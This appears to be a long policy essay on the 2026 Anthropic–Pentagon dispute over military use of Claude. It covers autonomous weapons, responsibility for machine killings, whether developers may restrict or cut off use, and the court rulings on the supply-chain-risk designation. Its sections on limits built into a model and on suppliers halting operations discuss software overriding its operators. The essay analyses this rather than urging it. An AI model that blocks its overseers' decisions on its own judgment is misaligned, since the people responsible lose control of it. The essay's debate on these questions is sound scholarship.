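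It is harder to establish how much uncertainty Anthropic's terms caused. Michael told Pirate Wires that he had found 25 pages of restrictions in the contracts he inherited, including a ban on using Claude to plan strikes with missiles or bombs. Yet in his memorandum of 2 March, he described the disputed use of Claude during active operations as "clearly permitted" by the existing contract. The two statements may refer to different versions of the terms, since Anthropic loosened them over time. But if the contract clearly permitted the use, the episode is weak evidence that the wording left commanders in doubt. It is better evidence that an executive's question can alarm a customer regardless of the contract's terms.

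Anthropic could not stop a deployed copy of Claude, so "veto" overstates its power. Thayer makes the more modest claim that conditions on a critical technology create operational risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage. This is true, but a contract can reduce the risk without abolishing the limit. Standard US procurement contracts require a contractor to keep working while a dispute is pending. A similar clause could let the Pentagon continue a disputed use until the operation ended and leave the legal arguments until afterwards.

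### Whether the law is limit enough

Michael said in All-In's *Inside the Iran War and the Pentagon's Feud with Anthropic* (2026) that it was "our province to decide how we fight and win wars", so long as the Pentagon did so lawfully. He added that the department would also follow its own policies. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) does not defend the administration, but it argues that if the public finds autonomous warfare unacceptable, the remedy is to pass new legal restrictions on the military, because a company's refusal cannot be relied on to prevent it.

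Detailed statutes cover surveillance, but no treaty or US statute specifically sets out when a machine may choose a target, and the general rules of war leave much of the question open. An officer told to stay within the law would have a clear answer about attacking a hospital, but not about using a drone that mistakes one lorry in a hundred for a launcher.

In such cases, government lawyers are the first to judge what is legal, and often the only ones. From September 2025, US forces killed people on boats that the administration accused of carrying drugs. The Justice Department approved the strikes in a secret opinion, but many outside specialists in the law of war called them unlawful. In February 2025, Hegseth had replaced the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying he did not want them to be "roadblocks". Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* concludes that no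 reasonable person expects this Pentagon to comply meticulously with the law, and that a promise to keep to "all legal uses" is therefore worth little.

This objection also weakens the case for developers' limits. A government prepared to break the law is unlikely to be stopped by a usage policy, especially one that the supplier cannot enforce. And if Pentagon lawyers are biased judges of what the law allows, Anthropic's lawyers would be biased too when interpreting its contract, and they have no duty to the public and no access to the classified facts. Distrust of the administration is a better reason to withhold the model than to supply it under a contract that restricts its use.

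A deeper problem with the premise is that armed forces themselves do not treat the law as a sufficient limit. Rules of engagement routinely forbid attacks that the law would permit, and so do the Pentagon's policies on autonomous weapons. Michael complained on All-In that earlier rules of engagement had been punishing, and said that the department had relaxed them and pushed responsibility down to commanders in the field, but he still wanted them to have "red lines". Both sides therefore accept that a commander may have to work within limits stricter than the law, but they disagree about who may set those limits.

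### Ninety seconds to stop a missile

Michael's most effective example came from Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield, parts of which would be in orbit. In his scenario, China launches a hypersonic missile, and the United States has 90 seconds before the missile separates and releases decoys. Michael argued that a person could not react in time or tell the real payload from the decoys by eye. Software might do both and pick the interceptor best suited to the missile's path.

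The 90 seconds are only the time available to intercept the missile early in its flight, before the decoys make that harder. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's version of the hypothetical, the missile is intercontinental and takes about half an hour to reach its target. Ground-based interceptors can attack such a missile later in its flight, when officers have minutes to decide. The argument from speed is therefore strongest for weapons in orbit, which have to act first.

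A simple sum shows how little time a person would have:

time to decide = 90 seconds − time to detect and track the missile − interceptor's flight time

Suppose, for illustration, that sensors need 20 seconds to detect the launch and work out a track, and that the interceptor closes the distance at 5 kilometres a second. The last column also assumes that one officer must decide separately on each of ten missiles launched together.

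| Distance to the missile | Interceptor's flight time | Time left to decide on one missile | Time for each of ten missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 km | 30 seconds | 40 seconds | 4 seconds |
| 250 km | 50 seconds | 20 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 350 km | 70 seconds | None | None |

Michael is right that some defences would fail if a person had to approve every shot. An officer already watching the screen could approve firing a nearby interceptor at one missile, but with ten missiles the approval would be a formality. There would be no time in either case to call the system's developer in California.

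Anthropic did not insist on such a rule for missile defence. Albergotti reported that Amodei told Hegseth's team on 24 February that the Pentagon could use Claude to automate it. The company also offered an exception for a scenario Michael had imagined, in which a drone swarm descends at night on a base full of sleeping soldiers. Michael still rejected making exceptions, because he could not foresee every use over the next 20 years. "You can't lead tactical ops by exception," an official told Albergotti.

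In a post that Stratechery quotes, Palmer Luckey, the founder of the arms maker Anduril, asked what "defensive" would mean if a force were protecting something during its own attack, or if a carrier group were parked off the coast of a country that regarded it as the aggressor. Luckey sells autonomous weapons, so he has an interest in the answer, but his questions are good ones, because an exception that depended on whether a war or an operation was defensive would cause constant argument.

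An exception could cover the use of force against uncrewed objects in flight towards people, vehicles or territory that the armed force is protecting, whoever started the fighting. It would apply to Luckey's carrier group when it shot down missiles, but not when its drones searched the coast for launchers. The Pentagon's own exemptions for defensive weapons similarly depend partly on whether the targets are objects or people. Such a clause would not cover everything that might happen over 20 years, but the parties could revise it, as they revise other long contracts.

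Michael also called the missile case low risk, because the interceptor would be in space and aiming at something coming for the United States. But the target may be hard to identify within 90 seconds, because a missile still climbing over its own country can look much like a rocket carrying a satellite. In January 1995, Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, and Russia's leaders had several minutes to see that it was heading elsewhere. Software that had to fire within 90 seconds would not have that time, and it could start the war the shield was meant to prevent by destroying another nuclear power's space rocket.

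A general language model is also unlikely to do this work, because telling warheads from decoys requires specialised software trained on radar and infrared signals. The need for speed is a good argument for automatic missile defence, which many navies have had for decades, but a much weaker one for removing Anthropic's limit from every other use of Claude.

Michael wanted autonomy for more than defence. According to SecurityWeek, he saw Anthropic's restrictions as an obstacle to giving more autonomy to swarms of armed drones and underwater vehicles, in competition with China. He warned Anthropic that China would steal its models, strip out the safeguards and use them against American forces whose own copies still had the safeguards. If enemy swarms react within seconds, a force that waits for human approval may lose. But attacking faster does not make people near the target any safer, and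 Michael accepted this. He said on All-In in March that the Pentagon would not yet consider a system ready if it posed a real risk to civilians. He was close to Amodei on the state of the technology, but he rejected a supplier's right to decide for him whether a system was ready.

### One force, many suppliers

A modern attack may use software from a dozen companies. If five of them each forbid two uses, staff must check ten clauses before connecting the programs, and the combined system may do only what all five allow. Differences in terms also make a backup model less useful, because one with a narrower licence could not take over every task if the main model failed during an operation. Michael said he wanted several models on exactly the same terms so that he would have redundancy.

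He extended the point to weapons factories. He said Boeing could use Claude to design airliners but not fighter jets, because Anthropic's policy preferences might affect the results. His argument concerns trust in the model's output rather than conflicting conditions, so it would apply even if Anthropic had no usage policy for military customers.

Armies already fight with equipment and allies that come with conditions, which make a commander's job harder but not impossible. NATO governments restricted what their troops could do in Afghanistan, which greatly irritated the commanders there. Until November 2024 the United States did not let Ukraine fire its long-range ATACMS missiles deep into Russia. Ukraine kept fighting, but had to leave some airfields and depots alone. Governments that answer to their own voters set those conditions, so these cases are not a precedent for a company's authority.

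The Pentagon itself has agreed to different terms with OpenAI and Google. Commanders would benefit most from a common set of definitions, so that "autonomous" meant the same thing in every contract. Contracts could share these definitions whether they set strict limits or none.

### What the commander decides by switching a weapon on

When a weapon selects its own targets, the commander must exercise judgement before it selects one, rather than looking at each target and deciding whether to attack. The commander decides whether to use the weapon at all, what class of object it may attack, where and for how long, what error rate is tolerable given who is likely to be nearby, and when to call it back if that is possible.

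An officer who turns on an anti-drone laser at a base can still exercise real judgement. The officer controls the airspace, knows which friendly aircraft are due, and can keep the laser off while they land. Michael said that mistakes would matter little there because the laser would just miss a drone. He overlooked that it could hit a helicopter, but a competent officer can plan for that too.

Michael also described a "kill box" that Ukrainian and Russian forces use. When jamming cuts a drone's link, the drone searches a set area for the person it was sent after. The commander chooses the box but relies on the software to identify the right person and to detect whether he is by then carrying a wounded child. An officer who has watched the area for days may have good reason to expect only soldiers in it. Without that knowledge, the officer is doing little more than accepting a risk to strangers.

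The case for commanders rests on the experience and accountability of human officers. It weakens as a weapon takes over more of the decision, because the officers' experience then has less bearing on any particular death. A commander's knowledge of the enemy and the ground helps in choosing where the weapon may operate, but not in foreseeing how its software will behave there.

### The responsibility gap

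The philosopher Robert Sparrow set out the best-known version of this difficulty in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. A court could try a human pilot for a war crime for doing this. Sparrow asked who should be held responsible when a machine does it.

Sparrow argued that if an autonomous aircraft attacked the wrong people, its programmers might be to blame if they had been careless. But if they had warned the army that this could happen, the army took the risk knowingly. A system that learns from experience may also act in ways its programmers could not have predicted. The commanding officer accepted the risk by sending the aircraft out, but the more the aircraft chooses for itself, the less its choices follow from the officer's orders and the less fair it is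 to blame the officer for them. No one can punish the machine, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller replied in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) that responsibility is the wrong test. Engineers build bridges to a standard that makes collapse very unlikely but not impossible. If a bridge that met the standard collapses, there may be nobody to blame, and the victims have not necessarily suffered an injustice. They argue that the test should be whether the authorities set a tolerable level of risk and shared it fairly. Applied to weapons, this would shift attention from the officer on duty to the officials who approved the error rate. The comparison is weaker for civilians in a war zone, who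 never agreed to the risk and don't benefit from the weapons as people benefit from a bridge.

The officer might also accept responsibility, as Ramos did after his platoon fired on the wrong place. Commanders already answer for soldiers whose actions they cannot fully foresee. But a soldier who shoots prisoners is also responsible, and the commander is responsible for failing to prevent or punish the act. If a machine shoots them, it bears no responsibility, which leaves only the commander's share.

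Part of this gap also exists in law. Attacking civilians is a war crime only if the attacker meant to do it or, on some readings, was reckless, so an officer who in good faith released a well-tested drone that then killed civilians would not normally be guilty. The rule that makes commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes does not apply either, because a drone is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. US military law can still punish an officer for negligent dereliction of duty, and the state can pay compensation, but neither treats the deaths as a wrong comparable to the one Sparrow's pilot committed.

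The gap is narrow for the laser at the base, whose behaviour an officer can largely predict, and wide for a language model that interprets orders and acts on them in a city. It can also produce the opposite injustice, in which an operator takes the blame for the failure of a system they barely controlled. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. An officer who switched on a model-driven swarm could easily be blamed in this way.

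If commanders are to decide whether an AI weapon may select and engage targets, they should have the means to refuse. An officer held responsible for the weapon needs its error rates in conditions like those the officer faces, the developer's account of how the model tends to fail, and the authority to leave it switched off without harming their career. An "any lawful use" clause guarantees none of these, since it removes the developer's limit without requiring anyone to tell the commander why the limit existed.

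## The argument that developers may refuse

An officer's authority to use a weapon does not oblige any company to supply it. Even Thayer, who defends the Pentagon's position, accepts that a company may turn down government contracts. But "refusing" can mean four things, and a good argument for one may not support the others.

### Four kinds of refusal

Suppose the Pentagon wants a model that will find missile launchers and send armed drones to destroy them. The developer can decline to sell it. It can sell the model on condition that an officer approves every target. It can tell the buyer that it has built this limit into the product, for instance by training the model to refuse to attack without that approval. Or it can deliver the model without any limit and switch it off later, after learning of an attack the developer dislikes.

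If the developer declines to sell, the Pentagon is no worse off and can look for another supplier. A condition of sale restricts the Pentagon only with its agreement, and an officer who must break the condition to save lives can do so and face the legal consequences afterwards. A built-in limit removes that choice, because the software stops even when the officer is right that the limit should not apply. Accepting a condition therefore does not mean accepting software that enforces it. Internet Governance Project's *What Everyone Is Missing About Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) objects that built-in controls miss the context of real work, as disease researchers at the CDC found, and that the Pentagon could reasonably fear the same problem. It also calls Anthropic's refusal to give the Pentagon unrestricted permission justifiable.

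A developer that intervened after delivery would be judging a single attack in progress, with less information than the commander and none of the commander's legal responsibility. Hegseth's word "veto" describes such an intervention well, but hardly fits a decision not to sell. Amodei disclaimed any such role in February, saying in a statement quoted by DW that Anthropic had never tried to limit the use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner".

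### Freedom of contract

The simplest defence of refusal is that buyers and sellers may each choose whom they deal with and on what terms. Schneier on Security describes the original disagreement as ordinary procurement, in which companies decide whether to meet the Pentagon's requirements and at what price, and the Pentagon decides whom to buy from. In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), four trade groups told the appeals court that the Pentagon had turned a disagreement over commercial terms into a security finding. They warned that technology companies would reconsider whether selling to the government was worth the risk. The groups have money at stake because their members include government contractors, but the warning is plausible for firms that earn most of their income elsewhere.

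US procurement rules have long required agencies to buy commercial software on the licence terms offered to the public, provided that those terms fit federal law and meet the government's needs. That condition also protects the Pentagon. Astral Codex Ten argues that the Pentagon may reasonably refuse to sign a contract that restricts it, but that it had already signed the one in dispute.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) frames the dispute as whether a private company has the authority to withhold service for uses that the state has determined are lawful. But the fact that the state may lawfully do something does not oblige any particular supplier to help. For example, executions are lawful in Texas, but no chemist has to take part in one.

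A better objection is that the law does not let every supplier choose its customers. Power companies and railways generally have to serve everyone, because their customers often have no alternative. If only one developer could make a model the country needed, its freedom to refuse would be harder to defend. Anthropic was not the only such developer in February 2026, although a Pentagon official admitted to Axios that other companies' models were "just behind" for specialised government work.

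Freedom of contract supports a supplier's right to decline to sell, to sell on conditions, and to build in limits that the buyer knows about. It does not support a supplier that intervenes after delivery without having reserved the right to do so, because that supplier is breaking an agreement it chose to make. It also does not show that a limit is wise, since a company is equally free to set a foolish one.

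### Complicity

Many people refuse to sell something because they think the buyer will do wrong with it and that they would share the blame. In March 2026, 14 scholars writing as Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026) told the appeals court why they think autonomous weapons are wrong. They argue that a just war requires a person to judge whether the force in each violent act is proportionate to a legitimate military goal and respects the immunity of people who are not fighting. They think no autonomous weapon could ever meet these conditions, because the judgements require practical wisdom and are "not mere pattern matching". Unlike Amodei, they would keep the prohibition even if the weapon were perfectly reliable.

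The scholars do not explain why a supplier would share the guilt, but an older doctrine in Catholic moral theology could provide the reason. It holds that someone who helps a wrongdoer and shares the wrongdoer's aim is always at fault, while someone who helps without sharing the aim may be justified if the help is remote from the wrong and the reason for giving it is serious enough. A firm that trained a model to choose people to attack would be very close to the act, while one that sold the army a translation program would be far from it. This reasoning would let a developer refuse the targeting work and keep supplying the translation, which is roughly what Anthropic did.

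The scholars' premise is open to doubt. A commander who sends drones into empty desert for two hours has judged the likely harm beforehand, and the scholars would have to explain why that judgement is not particular enough. Their argument is also weak when applied to a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles, where there are seldom bystanders to protect.

Complicity is also hard to limit to autonomous weapons. In June, five human rights and technology groups filed Tech Justice Law Project's *Brief of Amici Curiae Human Rights and Technology Justice Organizations* (2026), which supports neither side. They argue that the use of Claude in Iran broke the law even though officers approved the strikes, because those officers had only seconds to assess each target. In their view, permissive usage policies could be evidence of Anthropic's complicity in war crimes, and its executives could face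 prosecution abroad.

The published strike rates do not establish that officers had only seconds. Courts also usually require proof that a helper at least knew of the crime, which would be difficult to show for a company that cannot see how its customer uses the model. But the groups also cite the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights, which set a higher standard for companies than criminal law does. Under these principles, a company should look for the risks its business creates and keep checking on them, whether or not the government obeys the law. A developer that expects to be unable to see how its model is used should therefore ask more questions before delivering it.

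If avoiding complicity justifies refusing to supply a system, it also seems to justify intervening once the system is in use. Honoring its contract would hardly absolve a supplier that knew a massacre was in progress. Musk gave this kind of reason for not activating Starlink near Crimea. But suppliers seldom learn enough in time to tell a massacre from a lawful attack that looks terrible on video. A rare clear case may excuse a supplier that intervenes, but it would be a poor reason to give every supplier the ability to shut off its systems.

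### A maker's duty to warn

Amodei told CBS, in an interview quoted by the newsletter Natural 20, "We don't want to sell something that we don't think is reliable." A manufacturer that knows of a danger must warn its customers, and American law applies a version of this duty to weapons. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

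This rule encourages the maker to warn the customer, then leaves the decision to the customer. Similarly, a drug company must warn doctors of the risks it knows about, but a doctor may prescribe the drug for a purpose the company never tested. So the duty to warn, taken alone, would support giving officers who might rely on Claude a frank document about how it fails, but it would not support a ban.

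A developer can reply that a warning protects people only if they, or someone acting for them, can use it. Families living beside a targeted launcher cannot refuse the risk as a patient can refuse a drug, and officers may never read a warning filed with the contract. That is a fair reason for the developer to attach conditions to the sale, as well as a warning, while the evidence is as limited as it was in early 2026.

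A developer that limits how its AI is used because the AI is unreliable also needs to state how reliable the system must become before it will lift the limit. Anthropic did not publish such a standard. The Catholic scholars contrast this with Waymo, which expects its self-driving cars to be at least ten times safer than human drivers.

### The gap left by law

No US statute specifically governs when a machine may choose a target. The Google and OpenAI employees who supported Anthropic in March argued that developers' limits are "a vital safeguard" against catastrophic misuse "in the absence of public law", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI and Google employees back Anthropic over basic human rights safeguards*.

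The objection is that a gap in the law does not give anyone the authority to fill it. Congress may have deliberately left the matter open to give the armed forces discretion. Rosen, in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, agrees that existing law leaves significant gaps but argues that contracts are no substitute for proper rules. She notes that OpenAI settled its safeguards hurriedly, in private and without congressional oversight.

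The argument depends largely on whether the developer is setting a rule for the country or only for its own product. Anthropic's limit did not stop the Pentagon from building autonomous weapons with other software, so it settled the question only for Anthropic's own contract. For the same reason, it gives the public little protection. Amodei has asked Congress to set limits, according to the introduction to The Singju Post's (2026) transcript of his CBS interview. If Congress instead passed a law allowing what Anthropic forbids, the company could still refuse on grounds of conscience or reliability, but it could no longer argue that nobody had decided the question.

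### Execution drugs, shells and cluster bombs

Drug companies have similarly tried to stop American states from using their products in executions. In 2011 the Danish company Lundbeck changed how it distributed pentobarbital, a sedative, to keep it from prisons that wanted it for lethal injections. Pfizer imposed similar controls on seven drugs in 2016. Both companies announced their limits and continued to supply hospitals. When Nevada planned to use a sedative made by Alvogen in a 2018 execution, the company sued, saying the state had obtained the drug by subterfuge, and a judge halted the execution.

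Few people say that Pfizer usurped the states' power to punish. The states kept that power and looked for other ways to carry out executions. Some bought drugs from small pharmacies whose names they kept secret, and Alabama began to use nitrogen gas in 2024. Some of the substitutes were worse, as in 2014, when Arizona took nearly two hours to kill Joseph Wood with a different combination of drugs. The comparison therefore supports a supplier's right to set conditions, but does not show that they will reduce suffering. Refusal is also easier to defend here than in the military case, because a state can postpone an execution, while an army under attack has to respond.

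A shell-maker that asked to approve each target would be in a much weaker position, because it knows nothing about the target that the army does not and would be making the commander's decision case by case. Schneier on Security notes that tanks and hand grenades come without ethical guard rails. But the shell-maker could properly forbid firing in extreme cold if its fuses failed there, because it knows how the fuses work. It could also stop making a kind of shell altogether. Textron, the last US maker of cluster bombs, stopped making them in 2016, although American forces could lawfully use them. It cited the difficulty of getting sales approved, but the effect on supply was the same as if it had refused on grounds of conscience.

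Anthropic's limit is more like the rule about cold weather than the demand to approve targets, because it covers a whole class of uses and rests partly on what the company knows about its product. The one difference is that engineers can describe exactly how a fuse fails, while "lethal autonomous warfare" has no agreed meaning.

### When the army has nowhere else to go

A sole supplier in wartime has the weakest claim to refuse. Grok also ran in Maven during the Iran war, so Zvi overstated Maven's dependence on Claude in *Anthropic and the Department of War* by writing that it relied exclusively on Claude and could not do its job without it. But Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, also judged that the Pentagon would need months to switch to "a more compliant rival".

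The Defense Production Act exists for emergencies of this kind. According to Understanding AI's *The Pentagon is making a mistake*, the president could have used it to change the terms of Anthropic's contract, or perhaps to make the company adapt the model. Regulations under the Act let a company reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale, or if the company does not supply the item. Lawyers could dispute whether a usage policy is a term of sale, and whether a Claude trained without limits is an item that Anthropic supplies.

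If an enemy were attacking and only one firm had a working defence, the state would be right to compel the firm to hand it over, as long as the firm was paid and could go to court. Congress would have authorised the state to do this, which is better than leaving a company executive or an official to improvise. But a model can be unreliable even when no other firm can supply one, so the emergency justifies taking only what exists, and only for a use it is fit for.

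A supplier can also abuse an army's dependence by changing its terms once the army has built its work around the product. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) calls this danger "supplier boundary control", in which a company's policies, updates or withdrawal can narrow what an armed force can do. Rosen points out that in this dispute it was the customer who changed the terms.

The danger is still real, because executives change their minds. Google dropped its pledge on weapons after seven years. Amodei told CBS that Anthropic would not change its two limits, but his promise does not bind a future chief executive. The best-known changes so far have loosened restrictions, but new owners or a staff revolt could lead a company to tighten them. A buyer can guard against this by fixing the terms for the length of the contract and securing the right to return to an earlier version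 of the model.

### Scarcity, and the rival who says yes

Only a few firms can build the most capable models, so a private firm's refusal can limit what a country's forces do. Citizens did not choose the people who make that decision and cannot remove them. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) credits Anthropic with resisting a government more forcefully than any other major AI company, but holds that the question belongs to "legislatures, treaties, and democratic publics". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power, which Nolan read as a dig at Anthropic.

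Nobody elected Altman either, and the public had no more say in OpenAI's decision to supply the Pentagon than in Anthropic's refusal. Both decisions affected what American forces can do, so the objection applies to any private choice about scarce military technology. It is strongest when firms act together. If every capable developer agreed to refuse the same use, a few companies would in effect have made a national rule, and the Pentagon could not avoid it by changing suppliers.

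The opposite objection is that refusing achieves nothing, because a competitor will step in. OpenAI made its deal within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing. After Google left Project Maven, Amazon and Microsoft took over the work, according to Nolan. The result can be worse than if the first firm had stayed. A model that wrongly flags 1% of 9,900 ordinary vehicles as launchers raises 99 false alarms. If its developer withdraws and the army buys one that wrongly flags 2%, the number rises to 198. But the result could be better if the army, lacking a model it trusts, keeps officers checking every vehicle.

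The objection that a rival will do the work anyway will not persuade someone who refuses on grounds of complicity, any more than a doctor would join in torture because a less skilled one was available. The objection is a serious problem for a developer whose stated aim is to prevent harm. Critics, though, cannot fully maintain both that a refusal is futile and that it gives the company too much power over the country. If a rival can replace the company within hours, the company has little power, and if no rival can, its refusal is far from futile.

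### Amodei's remark on Minab

In a June 2026 interview with Bloomberg, Amodei called the missile strike on the school in Minab "a really terrible thing to happen" and said he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played (Manson and Chang, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Doesn’t Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike*). But he said that using Claude in the strike would not have violated Anthropic's policies. The company's principle was that a person makes the final decision, and he thought the military had followed it. He added that the strike illustrated why the principle mattered.

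The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) objected that Amodei could not know whether the military had followed the principle without knowing how it had used the model. He had said only that he thought it had, but Anthropic's limit has a larger weakness. If an officer approved the attack on the school from an outdated file, the attack complied with the limit, which did not protect the children.

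Several critics had already called the limits too weak. In Abolitionist Law Center's *Human Rights & Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court to Take into Account* (2026), Maddy Batt of Tech Justice Law calls the restrictions "meager" because they permit mass civilian deaths abroad and mass surveillance of non-citizens in the United States. The New Republic's *Claude Is Guilt-Ridden About the War* asks what the company's "seemingly principled stand" was worth when US forces used Claude to attack Iran. The scholar Peter Asaro told Scientific American that campaigners worry about software that picks targets even when it does not strictly count as an autonomous weapon. But he added that if people decide which of the software's targets to bomb, the process has the supervision campaigners want to require.

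Michael thought the same limits were far too strong. Amodei answered that they were narrow, and he told CBS that Anthropic accepted 98% to 99% of the military's uses, according to Fortune (2026). In the June interview, he defended Claude's part in helping US forces hit more targets, saying that a stronger military deters wars and that "you basically have to leave policy in the hands of the military decision makers".

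The limit's narrowness makes it easier to justify but less useful. A clause that might have saved the school would have had to govern how officers review targets. A developer that demanded this would be telling a headquarters how to run its staff, and would need far better reasons than Anthropic gave. The limit Anthropic chose leaves commanders nearly all their freedom, so they can still make the mistake that people had most reason to fear in the spring of 2026.

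### What employees asked for

In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter saying that the company should not be in the business of war, even though Project Maven's software only labelled objects in drone footage. Employees in 2026 mostly asked for less. Nearly 900 people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their leaders to refuse two uses, domestic mass surveillance and autonomous lethal targeting. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* reports that the letter called on executives to "stand together" against the Pentagon's demands. Joint refusal is the kind that would give companies the most power over public policy.

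Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over its Pentagon agreement. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". Her complaint was partly about haste, and someone who favoured the deal could share it. *OpenAI, Google Workers Back Anthropic In DOD Usage Feud* (Briseño, 2026) reports that employees of the two companies again told the California court in June that lethal weapons without human oversight carried several risks.

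The signatories were a small minority, since Google alone employs well over 100,000 people. *Why I left Google DeepMind*, an essay by a former researcher there, describes asking many senior people in the field to act, nearly all of whom declined. Jeff Dean, who had pledged in 2018 never to support the development of killer robots, did agree to sign the March brief. Employees have no better democratic mandate than executives, but they know how the models fail and they can leave. An employer that ignores them may therefore lose the people who could tell a customer what the model cannot do.

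### What makes a limit more legitimate

A developer should state its limit openly so that officers can plan around it. Hiding the limit amounts to sabotage, even if the motive is good. But openness is risky for the developer. Judge Lin found in August that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public stance, according to a CNN report quoted in CDR Salamander's *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (2026). A month later, the appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company, according to Reuters.

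The buyer needs the terms before it comes to depend on the product, and notice of any change long enough to find a replacement. The limit should be narrow, and clear enough that an officer and the developer's lawyer would usually read it the same way. The developer's claim is stronger if the buyer can get a comparable product elsewhere, and if the developer has no means of stopping an operation that has begun. Judged by these tests, the cases come out very differently:

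| Limit | Did the buyer know beforehand? | Is it narrow? | Could the buyer go elsewhere? | Can the supplier stop an operation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's on autonomous weapons | Yes | Yes, but the wording is vague | Yes, after some months | No |
| Pfizer's on execution drugs | Yes | Yes | Yes, sometimes to worse methods | Only through a court |
| A shell-maker's approval of each target | Only that it must ask | No | Depends on the shell | Yes |
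| OpenAI's classifiers in the cloud | In outline | Depends on what they block | Yes | Yes |
| Starlink's reported cut-off near Kherson | No | No | Hardly | Yes |
| Microsoft's on mass surveillance | Yes | Yes | Yes, within days | Yes, in its own cloud |

Some tests matter more than others. A sole supplier with an open, narrow limit has a reasonable case in peacetime, but commanders worry about any supplier that can halt an attack midway, however well it drafted its terms. Anthropic's limit does well on most of the tests but is weakest on clarity.

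## What the courts have ruled

The courts had to decide whether the government could lawfully declare Anthropic a supply chain risk after failing to get the company's limits removed, not whether those limits were legitimate. They gave opposite answers, partly because they were applying different statutes.

### Two statutes and two courts

Congress passed the older statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010 because it worried that a worldwide electronics industry had left the Pentagon open to attack through its suppliers. The statute lets the secretary of defense exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, command and weapons. It defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage such a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. A chip maker that hid a switch in a military radio for a foreign spy service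 would clearly pose such a risk.

The newer statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its definition of supply chain risk uses "any person" where the older one uses "an adversary", and its list of harmful acts ends with "otherwise manipulate" instead of "otherwise subvert". Under either statute, the secretary must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The 2010 statute also requires him to tell committees of Congress which less intrusive measures he considered. The 2018 Act requires him to give the supplier notice and a chance to respond, though he may delay this for an urgent security reason.

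A supplier can challenge an exclusion under the 2018 Act only in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The 2010 statute has no such rule, so Anthropic challenged its designation under that statute before Judge Rita Lin in the federal district court in San Francisco. It also asked her to strike down the president's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with the company.

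### The first orders, in March and April

On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, an order that holds until the judge decides the case. It blocked the president's order, Hegseth's ban and the designation under the 2010 statute. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent the department from lawfully switching to other developers. The government appealed on 2 April but never asked for an emergency suspension of the injunction.

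On 8 April, three D.C. Circuit judges ruled the other way, refusing to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 Act. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI technology during a war. But they agreed to hear the case quickly. In the meantime, civilian agencies could use Claude again, but the Pentagon could still exclude it from its own contracts.

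The same three judges heard argument on 19 May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as worrying that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*.

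### Lin's ruling for Anthropic

Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. To win its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected what it had said, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same even without the speech.

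The government argued that the case was only a contract dispute and involved no speech. Lin answered that contract negotiations can raise matters of great public concern, and that the proper limits on the government's use of advanced AI are one of them. She relied mostly on what officials had written to assess their motive. Hegseth's post had attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "ideology", and Michael's memorandum cited the company's hostility in the press as a reason for raising its risk level. Hegseth also announced the penalty on social media before his staff had begun the formal process. Lin thought this made little sense except as an attempt to make a public example of the company.

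The government's best reply was that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without any penalty, and that Hegseth acted only after the company refused his contract term. Lin found this inconsistent with the government lawyers' argument that the Pentagon feared secret tampering whatever the contract allowed. If so, signing would not have removed the danger, so Anthropic's refusal to sign could not explain the penalty.

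That argument identifies a real inconsistency but does not establish motive. On 24 February Hegseth threatened to designate the company if it refused his term, not if it criticised him. Amodei's public statement two days later was both a refusal and a criticism, and nobody can know what Hegseth would have done if Amodei had refused in a private letter. The breadth of the government's response is better evidence for Lin's view, because a dispute over one clause in a Pentagon contract does not explain why the Treasury had to stop using Claude.

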